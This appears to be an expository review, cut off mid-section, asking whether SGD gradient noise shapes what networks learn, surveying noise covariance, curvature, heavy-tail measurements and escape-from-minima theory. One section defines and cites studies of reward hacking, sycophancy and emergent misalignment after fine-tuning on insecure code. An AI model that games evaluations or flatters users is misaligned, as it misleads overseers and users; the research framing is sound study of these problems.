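# Does gradient noise shape the behaviours and values a neural network learns?

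## Gradient noise and the ways training can shape behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A loss function measures how badly they fit. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, so each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step takes too much computation, so in practice developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes it on a small random batch. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on that batch and the gradient on all the training data. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the data at every step and so has no gradient noise. Researchers have argued for decades over whether the noise is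 only a side effect of saving computation or also influences what kind of network training produces.

Gradient noise could shape a network's behaviour because training data usually leave much of that behaviour undetermined. Consider a model that multiplies two input features by parameters $a$ and $b$ and adds the results. If both features equal 1 in every training example, the model always predicts $a+b$ in training. Suppose the best prediction is 2. Then $(a,b) = (1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ all fit equally well, but they predict 1, 2 and 0 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. If the second feature is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in the situations the model is meant for, the model's performance in those situations depends heavily on which pair training happens to reach.

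The same thing happens in full-size systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in training pipelines for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data similar to their training data, but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them under other conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside an expert bot that knows the order. In training, following the bot earns the same reward as visiting the spheres correctly. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and incurred repeated penalties. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement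 Learning* (2021) makes the general point that optimizing an objective does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

So something besides the loss must determine which solution training reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Its possible sources include gradient noise, the starting parameters and the rule that turns gradients into steps.

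### How large the noise is

Write $g_B$ for the gradient on a batch of $B$ examples and $G$ for the gradient on all the data. Then

$$g_B = G + \xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\xi) = C/B,$$

where $\xi$ is the gradient noise and $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compute $C$ by averaging the product of each example's gradient with its own transpose and subtracting the same product for $G$.

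The two-parameter model makes this concrete. Give it four training examples with labels 0, 4, 2 and 2, let the loss be half the squared error, and suppose the model currently predicts 3. The derivative of each example's loss with respect to $a$ is the prediction minus the label: 3, −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 2. A batch of one therefore has noise variance 2, and a quarter of the time it sends $a$ the wrong way. A batch of two drawn with replacement has variance 1. (Drawn without replacement, it has variance 2/3, since a batch of all four has no noise at all. With a large dataset the distinction barely matters until the batch is a sizeable share of the data.)

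With more than one parameter, the noise covariance is a matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each parameter, and their sum, the trace, is the total variance. The other entries describe how the noise in different parameters varies together. In the example, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so every entry of $C$ is 2 and the noise always pushes $a$ and $b$ up or down together. This is an extreme case of anisotropic noise, which is much larger in some directions than in others. Isotropic noise is equal in all directions.

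How much the noise disturbs training also depends on the learning rate $\eta$, which multiplies the gradient in each step. One step adds noise with covariance $\eta^2 C/B$. Travelling a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the covariance that builds up on the way is proportional to $\eta C/B$. The ratio $\eta/B$ is the noise scale, and doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, which also lowers the noise scale. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) points out that raising the batch size achieves the same reduction.

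The literature uses the term inconsistently. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call $\eta/B$ the temperature, while *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) defines a noise scale with an extra factor, the number of training examples. The "gradient noise scale" that Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in more than 400 training runs in *OpenGNS* is a different quantity, the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of $G$. It equals 2 in the four-example case. This quantity compares noise with signal at a given moment of training and, unlike the learning rate, is not set directly.

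The ratio $\eta/B$ is also an approximation for plain SGD. It assumes that steps are small and that the noise is not heavy-tailed (heavy-tailed noise produces very large values far more often than a normal distribution does). For Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, earlier work found that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, and some of Aach and colleagues' runs fit that rule.

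### Curvature, flat minima and repeated data

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. If the curvature in some direction at a minimum is $\lambda$, moving a small distance $\delta$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\lambda\delta^2/2$. The loss therefore rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one. Curvature also limits the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss, full-batch gradient descent converges only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{max}$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Training with very large batches runs into this limit. Smith and colleagues note that past some batch size, the learning rate can no longer increase in proportion to the batch size, so the noise scale has to fall.

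Much of the theory connects noise with flatness, and *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) reported that the width of the minimum SGD reaches correlates with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. But two minima can differ in flatness without differing in behaviour. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with loss $(ab-1)^2/2$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, but the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

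Gradient noise also depends on how often training revisits its data. In many-pass training, common for image classifiers, the network sees each example dozens or hundreds of times and may come to fit every one perfectly, at which point each example's gradient is zero and so is the noise. In one-pass training, usual for pretraining language models, the network sees each example about once, so it is natural to measure the noise against the average gradient over the whole source of the data. This noise persists even at the best possible parameters, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, just as identical inputs in the four-example case carry the labels 0 and 4, and the per-example gradients therefore still differ. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) argues that implicit bias has little overfitting to prevent in language models, since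 their loss on training text is close to their loss on fresh text from the same source, but that it can select among models that predict text equally well and differ in how their representations serve other tasks.

### Size, structure, draw and update rule

Claims that "noise" shapes a network often conflate the size of the noise, its structure, its particular draw and the optimizer's update rule. For example, when the two-parameter model starts at $(0,0)$ and the labels average 2, full-batch gradient descent always moves $a$ and $b$ equally and ends at $(1,1)$. SGD on the same data jitters around the best prediction, but its noise also moves $a$ and $b$ equally, so they stay equal at every batch size. Changing the size of this noise therefore doesn't affect the relative weight of the two features.

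If the noise is instead isotropic with the same total variance, it has a component along the line of equally good solutions, so the difference between $a$ and $b$ begins to wander. Where it stops depends on the particular random numbers drawn, so the result reflects both the structure of the noise and the draw. If there is no noise at all but the update rule takes steps twice as large for $a$ as for $b$, training ends at $(4/3, 2/3)$, a model that relies more on the first feature. In real networks, unlike in this example, the curvature changes along the set of good solutions, which lets noise confined to a few directions push the parameters along that set.

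Each of these effects requires a different comparison. To isolate the effect of structure, Zhu and colleagues changed the direction of the noise while holding the trace of its covariance fixed. To see the effect of the draw, experimenters repeat a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices. The seed commonly sets both the initial parameters and the order of the data, so variation between seeds measures the effect of the draw alone only if the initial parameters stay the same. A wide spread between seeds may mean only that training is sensitive to small random differences, and it doesn't imply that more noise would shift the average outcome.

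The clearest evidence that the update rule itself shapes what a network learns comes from training without gradient noise. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point to work showing that full-batch gradient descent also regularizes implicitly, and argue that different optimizers carry different biases. In ordinary training, the effects of the update rule and the noise are harder to separate, because optimizers such as Adam and Muon compute their rescaling from noisy gradients. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang (2026) found that the ranking of optimizers for language-model pretraining changed with batch size, even after extensive tuning. Swapping the optimizer at one batch size may therefore not isolate the effect of the update rule from that of the noise.

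### Why runs need a matched loss

Batch size and learning rate also change how much a network learns, and overlooking this is the most common way for a study of noise to go wrong. One pass through a dataset of 50,000 examples gives 1,000 updates at batch size 50 but only 100 at batch size 500. Smith and colleagues distinguish comparisons with equal passes, where large batches get fewer updates, from comparisons with equal updates, where large batches process more examples. Critics had attributed much of the apparent advantage of small batches to comparing at equal passes and to badly tuned learning rates. With the learning rate tuned at each batch size and 9,725 updates for every run, an image classifier's test accuracy still fell from 94.9% at batch size 2,048 to 92.5% at 16,384. Large batches reached lower training losses, so too little learning cannot explain the drop.

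A similar problem arises in one-pass training, where the number of updates grows in proportion to the data. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that seven optimizers learned at different speeds per step, but as the data grew, the best loss for a given amount of data improved at the same rate for all seven. Comparing two optimizers by steps can therefore give a different result from comparing them by examples.

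A comparison at matched loss uses runs, or points within runs, that have reached the same training loss. Such comparisons are almost essential for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increases as the loss on a harmful fine-tuning dataset falls, so any setting that only slows learning will appear to protect against misalignment. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares forgetting under different optimizers at the same fine-tuning loss, because longer fine-tuning itself causes more forgetting.

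Training length can make two runs differ even when they reach the same loss. On simplified text datasets, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. However, *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the pretraining data had the largest effect on the relation between a language model's training loss and its loss on downstream tasks, while optimizer settings had little or no effect. This is a good reason to expect optimizer settings to have only small effects on general performance once the loss is matched. It is weaker evidence about specific dispositions, which can change a lot without changing the average score across benchmarks.

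### From a behaviour to a value

The experiments on language models mostly measure four behaviours. Refusal means explicitly declining a request because it is harmful, unsafe or disallowed, as in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). A model that fails at a harmful task for lack of skill has not refused it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not count politeness, warmth or genuine agreement on their own as sycophancy. Reward hacking, as the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it, is getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation without accomplishing the intended task.

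Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it appears on prompts and in content outside the fine-tuning domain and is not a by-product of lost competence. Emergent misalignment also differs from weakened refusal. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, and that models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

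A change in one of these rates is a change in behaviour, but not necessarily in values. A workable definition of a value is a disposition, inferred from behaviour, that stays consistent across many settings, including ones unlike training. This resembles dispositionalism in the philosophy of mind, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. The definition doesn't require the network to have feelings or to store a goal internally.

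The definition is hard to meet in practice. A model's stated preferences can differ from its choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) studies this gap using economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. *STONIC* (2026) therefore tests models on the same situations by asking them to endorse a value, to choose between options and to respond freely. Consistency under rewording is also not enough, because answers can change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five language models and embedded the same questions in tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The task shifted the answers far more than paraphrase did. The models' implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

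Tests are most informative when rival explanations predict different behaviour, as in the test with the misleading bot and the agent among the spheres. To attribute a change in a model's values to gradient noise, an experimenter would need to vary the noise while holding the data and the update rule fixed, and compare runs at matched loss. The change would also need to recur across such tests and exceed the usual variation between random seeds.

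## Measurements of the noise: its direction and its extremes

To measure gradient noise, researchers hold a network's parameters fixed, compute the gradient on many different batches and subtract the full gradient from each. The resulting vectors show how large the noise is in each direction and how often it is far larger than usual. Theories about which solutions the noise makes more likely rely on assumptions about both, so measurement errors carry over into the theories.

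The noise covariance is hard to measure mainly because of its size. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has about 128 million entries for a network with 11,330 parameters and a billion billion for one with a billion. Researchers therefore study small networks, single weight matrices, or only the directions in which the noise is largest. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the noise along it. For the Hessian, each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

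### Why noise tends to follow curvature

In the two-parameter model with labels 0, 4, 2 and 2, the curvature and the noise lie in the same single direction. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, and every entry of the noise covariance is 2. The direction is the same because each example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its features, and the features also determine the curvature. The factor of 2 is the variance of the labels, which is twice the loss at the best prediction. If all four labels were 2, the noise would disappear and the curvature would stay the same.

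For classifiers the argument goes through the Fisher information matrix. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Differentiating it twice gives

$$\nabla^2(-\log p) = (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

If labels occur exactly as often as the model predicts, the last term averages to zero. Weighting it by each label's probability $p$ and summing over the possible labels leaves the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The Hessian then equals the average of the remaining term, which is the Fisher information matrix.

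The noise covariance is almost the same average, but it uses the labels in the training set and subtracts $GG^\top$, where $G$ is the full gradient. Because $G$ is small near a minimum, Zhu and colleagues treat the covariance as roughly equal to the Hessian when data is plentiful and the parameters are close to those that generated the data. For a network with one hidden layer, a fixed output layer and squared error, they also prove that close to a minimum, the noise along the sharpest direction is at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if the covariance were exactly proportional to the Hessian.

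The weak step is the assumption about labels. In most image datasets each picture has one fixed label, so a model whose predictions matched the labels would have to give every correct label probability 1. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that a standard classifier can do this only with infinitely large weights. If a two-class model gives the correct label probability $p$, an example's squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)$, both measured with respect to the score that the model converts into a probability. At $p = 0.6$ these are 0.16 and 0.24, but at $p = 0.99$ they are 0.0001 and 0.0099. Examples that the model fits badly therefore make up a much larger share of the noise than of the curvature.

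Strict proportionality between the Hessian and the noise covariance also fails a check of units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 and the covariance by 100, so any constant linking the two must depend on the scale of the loss, as the factor of 2 did above.

### How closely the two matrices match

Zhu and colleagues (2019) made their main measurement on a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters. The training set was 1,200 pictures of clothing, 200 of them with random labels. They ran full-batch gradient descent until the network fitted every picture, then switched to SGD with batches of 20. The Hessian's eigenvalues were very uneven, with the 140th largest only about 1% of the largest. They multiplied the Hessian by the noise covariance matrix and took the trace, which weights the noise in each direction by the curvature there. The result was well above the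 value for isotropic noise of the same total variance. It also fell by a factor of about ten million during the SGD run, which they took as a sign that SGD had reached a minimum it would almost never leave. However, the noise itself shrinks as a network fits its examples more closely, so the fall doesn't measure flatness alone.

Later work confirmed that the noise and the curvature are aligned but replaced the claim that they are proportional. Zhang, Yang and Tu trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then compared the two matrices within a single layer of about 2,500 weights. Along the Hessian's leading directions, the noise variance grew as a power of the curvature:

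$$C_{ii} \propto H_{ii}^{\gamma}.$$

An exponent $\gamma$ of 1 would mean that noise variance is proportional to curvature. The measured exponents ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 with squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 with cross-entropy, the loss for which the Fisher argument was made. At an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance, so the noise is even more concentrated in sharp directions than the older approximation implied.

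They attribute this to the Hessian averaging the curvature of single examples, while the covariance depends on the average squared curvature. From this they derive that $\gamma$ should lie between 1 and 2 near a minimum. They also investigated why the two losses differ. Under cross-entropy, examples with unusually high curvature tend to have their sharpest direction aligned with the sharp directions of the whole loss. When they gave those examples the same leading curvature, $\gamma$ fell towards 1, but the same change made little difference under squared error.

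The eigenvectors of the noise covariance and the Hessian match closely but not exactly. If they were identical, the noise in different Hessian directions would be uncorrelated. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the covariance. Another standard measure, which gives more weight to the few largest directions, sometimes showed a worse match than the random baseline. The exponent also varies from layer to layer, and Zhang, Yang and Tu found that batch size and learning rate can change it, though it stayed between 1 and 2.

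In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) compared the top directions of the two matrices in a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The overlap was nearly perfect for the top nine directions. Both datasets have ten classes, and the differences between each class's average gradient and the overall gradient, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so they span at most nine directions. Those nine directions closely match the top directions of both matrices. Much of the largest noise therefore comes from the mix of classes in a batch. For example, a batch with too many cats and too few trucks pushes the parameters along one of these directions.

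This explanation doesn't carry over directly to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) with very unequal frequencies. Researchers have also made far fewer measurements on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the leading directions in the attention weights of a two-layer transformer, trained with squared error on 1,000 examples from a sentiment dataset. It estimates the noise directions from 200 batch gradients without subtracting the mean, so a large average gradient would also show up as a leading direction. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) measures the noise in six weight matrices of a transformer with frozen parameters. It finds that the noise is clearly anisotropic,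 but this alone does not show that the noise follows the curvature.

Theory gives some reason to expect that it does. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves, for the simplified training problem it analyses, that the noise variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature up to constant factors. Zhang, Yang and Tu expect their power law to extend to transformers, with different exponents. The objection about fixed labels is also weaker for text, because a model can match the frequencies of different continuations without infinite weights. The Fisher approximation could therefore work better for language models than for image classifiers. That prediction still needs a measurement at realistic scale.

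### The tail index and the 2019 measurements

The covariance does not show how often extreme values occur. For noise with a power-law tail, the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Values beyond $2x$ are about half as common as values beyond $x$ when the index is 1.1, and about a thousandth as common when it is 10. If the index is below 2, the variance is infinite. A normal distribution has no finite index because its tail falls faster than any power. Its values beyond six standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than those beyond three.

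Many theorists assume that gradient noise is normal because the noise on a batch is an average over examples. Under the central limit theorem, sums of many independent values with finite variance approach a normal distribution. If the variance is infinite and the tails follow a power law, the sums instead approach an alpha-stable distribution, which has an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The sum of $n$ independent values from such a distribution has the same shape as one value but is $n^{1/\alpha}$ times as wide. An index of 2 gives the normal distribution, for which averaging over 100 times as many examples reduces the noise to a tenth of its size. At an index of 1.1, it would reduce the noise only to about two thirds.

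Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban used this widening to estimate the index in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They split the training data into batches, computed the noise vector for each and joined the vectors into one list of numbers. They divided the list into groups, added up each group and compared the typical size of a sum with that of a single entry. For groups of 100 entries, the index is 2 if the sums are typically 10 times as large as single entries, and 1.1 if they are about 66 times as large.

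They applied this to fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). All the estimates were far below 2. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks, and AlexNet settled at 1.0 to 1.1 once it was wide enough to perform reasonably well. They varied the batch size in the fully connected networks, and larger batches barely changed the index. They concluded that gradient noise is strongly heavy-tailed and that larger batches do not make it normally distributed.

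An alpha-stable distribution can't exactly describe gradient noise from a fixed training set. At fixed parameters, a finite set of examples gives a finite set of gradients, so the variance is finite and inversely proportional to the batch size. The alpha-stable description could still hold over a limited range of values, and measurements can test whether it does.

### Tails across parameters and tails across batches

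Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, found light tails. They wanted to test the effect of adding heavy-tailed noise to training, so they first needed to know whether ordinary training already had it. They examined LeNet, a small convolutional network, on pictures of clothing, and two larger convolutional networks of the VGG family on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They took measurements at the start, middle and end of training and used four diagnostics, since no single estimator of tails is reliable:

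- Quantile plots set the largest observed values against those expected from a known distribution. The tails were much lighter than a power law with index 2 or even 10, and seemed to lie between a normal and a lognormal distribution.
- The mean residual life is the average amount by which values exceed a threshold, given that they exceed it. It grows without limit for heavy tails as the threshold rises, but here it fell.
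- Hill plots estimate the index from the largest values only. Most estimates stayed well above 10 and almost none dropped below 2.
- PLFIT, a program that chooses automatically how many of the largest values to use, gave indices from 5.0 to 35.1.

Hill plots and PLFIT return a tail index even for data without a power-law tail, so an estimate of 14 is not evidence that the noise has a power-law tail with that index. The estimates do rule out an index near 1.1 for these networks.

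A difference in method explains the conflict with Şimşekli and colleagues better than the difference in networks does. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, separated two distributions that earlier work had mixed up. The distribution of gradients across parameters at one step usually had a power-law tail, while the distribution of a single parameter's gradient across batches was approximately normal for most parameters. They attribute the heavy tails mainly to the covariance, meaning that some parameters have much larger gradients than others, rather than to the random choice of batches.

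This can strongly affect the 2019 estimator. For example, suppose a network has 100 parameters whose noise is independent and exactly normal, with standard deviation 1 for 99 of them and 100 for the last. Given noise vectors from 100 batches, the estimator joins them into one list and adds up consecutive groups of 100 entries. Each sum contains one entry from the noisy parameter, so its standard deviation is about 100. The sums are typically 96 times as large as single entries, and the estimator gives an index of 1.01 even though no parameter has heavy-tailed noise. Batches 100 times as large shrink every entry by a factor of ten, so the index is still 1.01.

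So if the estimator was picking up differences between parameters, we would expect batch size to hardly matter, as was found. Such differences are a form of anisotropy, and the covariance measurements found a lot of it. Şimşekli and colleagues also showed that the length of the noise vector varied more between batches than the length of a normal random vector would. Strong anisotropy could produce some of that variation too. The length of a normal vector with millions of independent, equally noisy coordinates hardly changes because the fluctuations average out, but they do not average out when a few directions dominate.

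### Heavy-tailed parameters from light-tailed gradients

Other researchers found heavy tails in the parameters themselves, which is a separate matter. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, give an example with a single parameter $w$. The model predicts $xw$ for a label $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are fresh draws from a standard normal distribution at every step. With squared error and a learning rate of 1/2, one step of SGD is

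$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\right)w + \tfrac{1}{2}xy.$$

Most steps shrink $w$. But on about one step in 22, $x$ is above 2 or below −2, and the step overshoots zero so far that the first term is larger in magnitude than $w$ was. At $x = 3$, for example, $w$ is multiplied by −3.5. Two or three such steps close together produce a large spike. Over a long run, the values of $w$ have a power-law tail with an index of about 2.9.

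The gradient at any fixed $w$ has no heavy tail. It is $x^2w - xy$, a combination of products of normal variables, and the chance of a large value falls exponentially with its size. The heavy tail in $w$ comes from multiplying many ordinary random numbers. Gradients collected over the whole run would look heavy-tailed, because spikes in $w$ produce large gradients. Measuring gradient noise therefore requires holding the parameters fixed.

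Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, reached a similar result for linear regression with many parameters: the random multiplier is the main source of the heavy tails, and a fixed multiplier would not produce them. They still favoured describing SGD with alpha-stable noise when the index is below 2. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, challenged that choice. They approximated SGD by a continuous process driven by ordinary normal noise, with a covariance proportional to the loss times the Hessian. When the parameters drift away from the minimum, the loss rises and the noise grows with it, which is enough to make the parameters heavy-tailed. Without regularization, their upper bound on the tail index of the parameters is

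$$1 + \frac{2B}{\eta\,\lambda_{max}},$$

where $\eta/B$ is the noise scale and $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature. In one of their experiments on artificial data with a batch size of 1, the bound was 3.61 and a matching lower bound was 3.56. Doubling the batch size would raise the upper bound to 6.21. So batch size has a strong effect on the tails of the parameters in this setting, which does not contradict the 2019 result, since that concerned the gradients.

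Jiao and Keller-Ressel checked the bounds by repeating each training run 1,000 times from different starting points, on artificial data and on small images of handwritten digits. A t-distribution, which has power-law tails but can have finite variance, fitted the final parameters well, while the best alpha-stable fit greatly overestimated the extremes. All of these models are linear in the parameters being trained, so the formula may not apply to deep networks. Power-law tails are also hard to identify, even when theory guarantees them. In the one-parameter example, Hodgkinson and Mahoney ran ten million steps, and a standard test still could not rule out a lognormal tail.

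### What is settled, and for which networks

Measurements have established well that gradient noise in small fully connected and convolutional image classifiers is anisotropic, meaning larger in some directions than in others, and that its largest directions overlap with the sharpest directions of the loss. The exact proportionality between noise and curvature that Zhu and colleagues used in 2019 has not held up for cross-entropy, although it remains a fair approximation for squared error. Measurements also support anisotropy in transformers, but how the noise relates to curvature at the scale of current language models is still an open question.

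The evidence from 2021 and 2022 favours gradient noise that is light-tailed or roughly normal across batches in LeNet, VGG and similar image classifiers, but very unequal across parameters. It no longer supports treating an alpha-stable index near 1 as a property of the batch noise in these networks. Heavy-tailed parameters are well supported in linear regression, where ordinary gradient noise is enough to produce them.

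Transformers may differ here too, which bears on whether heavy tails explain Adam's advantage over SGD. The six weight matrices studied in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* had non-normal noise. Muon is an optimizer that equalizes the size of its step across the singular directions of a weight matrix. The experiment measured how much random variation Muon's updates accumulate relative to a matched linear update. Replacing the real noise with normal noise of the same mean and covariance changed this ratio by at most 0.012 in any layer at high momentum, so the shape of the tails hardly mattered for this measurement. But high momentum averages the gradient over many steps, which smooths out extremes, so the result is weaker evidence about optimizers that respond to each batch separately.

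## Theory: which solutions the noise favours

Gradient noise could influence the outcome of training in at least three ways. It could push the parameters out of sharp minima, combine with the finite step size to penalise large gradients, or leave the parameters in regions where the noise itself is weak. Theorists have analysed all three mathematically, under assumptions that often don't hold in real training.

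### Escape from sharp minima

Suppose training sits exactly at a minimum and noise starts to push the parameters around. Measure time $t$ as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In a direction where the noise has variance $v$ per unit of time, the displacement after a short time has variance $vt$. The loss rises by half the curvature $\lambda$ times the squared displacement, so on average it rises by $\lambda vt/2$. Adding this up over all directions gives the formula that Zhu and colleagues use to compare different kinds of noise:

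$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_0)] \approx \frac{t}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(HS).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian and $S = \eta C/B$ is the covariance that the noise adds per unit of time, so the trace again weights the noise in each direction by the curvature in that direction.

Suppose a minimum has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in 99 others, and the total noise variance is 100. Isotropic noise has variance 1 in every direction, so the trace of the Hessian times the noise covariance is 100 + 99 = 199. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the Hessian, about half of the variance falls in the sharp direction and the trace is about 5,075. The loss then starts to rise about 25 times as fast, with the same total noise. If the curvature were equal in every direction, the structure of the noise would make no difference to this rate.

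This calculation describes the first moments after the noise starts. On a quadratic bowl, Zhu and colleagues' exact expression for the expected rise in loss is $\frac{1}{4}\mathrm{Tr}((I - e^{-2Ht})S)$. It levels off at a quarter of the total noise variance, whatever the directions of the noise, because the gradient pulls the parameters back faster in the sharp directions, where noise raises the loss faster. In the example, the rise at $t = 1$ is 21.7 for isotropic noise and 23.3 for noise that follows the curvature, and both approach 25. A quick initial rise also doesn't guarantee that the parameters ever leave the minimum.

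To leave, they have to cross a barrier into another valley. Physicists have a standard calculation, which goes back to Hendrik Kramers in 1940, for how long a randomly jostled particle takes to do this. With isotropic normal noise of constant strength $D$, the average time grows as $e^{\Delta L/D}$, where $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, repeated the calculation with a noise covariance of $H/B$ and obtained

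$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{q}{h_a} + \frac{1-q}{|h_b|}\right)\right],$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

The escape time depends strongly on $h_a$ because $h_a$ is inside the exponential. If $2B\Delta L/\eta = 10$, $q = 1/2$ and $|h_b| = 1$, escape takes on average 90 times as long from a valley with $h_a = 1$ as from one with $h_a = 10$. Doubling the batch size raises this ratio to about 8,100. With isotropic noise, making the valley ten times as sharp in one direction shortens the escape time only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, at any noise level. Doubling the batch size also makes escape from the sharper valley take about 245 times as long, so Xie and colleagues conclude that large-batch training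 can't search for flat minima in a realistic time.

The results of these comparisons depend on holding the barrier height fixed. In a valley with constant curvature up to its rim, the height is half the curvature times the squared distance to the rim, so $\Delta L/h_a$ depends only on the width. A sharper valley of equal width has a higher barrier, but the extra noise offsets it, so the formula favours wide valleys as much as flat ones.

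Xie and colleagues assume that the noise is weak enough for escapes to be rare, that the loss is roughly quadratic around the minimum and the top of the barrier, and that the parameters reach a steady distribution within the valley before they leave it. On an artificial test function, measured escape times followed the predicted dependence on sharpness, batch size and learning rate, with correlations above 0.99. The assumption that the noise covariance equals $H/B$ is only roughly right for image classifiers. Under squared error, it fails completely once a network fits every example, because the noise then vanishes.

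### Escape by jumps

Heavy-tailed noise would change the picture. Under normal noise the parameters follow a continuous path and have to climb the barrier, but under alpha-stable noise with a tail index $\alpha$ below 2 they can jump over it. The chance per unit of time of a jump longer than $w$ is proportional to $(\varepsilon/w)^\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise level. Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, use the resulting formula for the average time to leave a valley whose rim is a distance $w$ away on each side:

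$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{w}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

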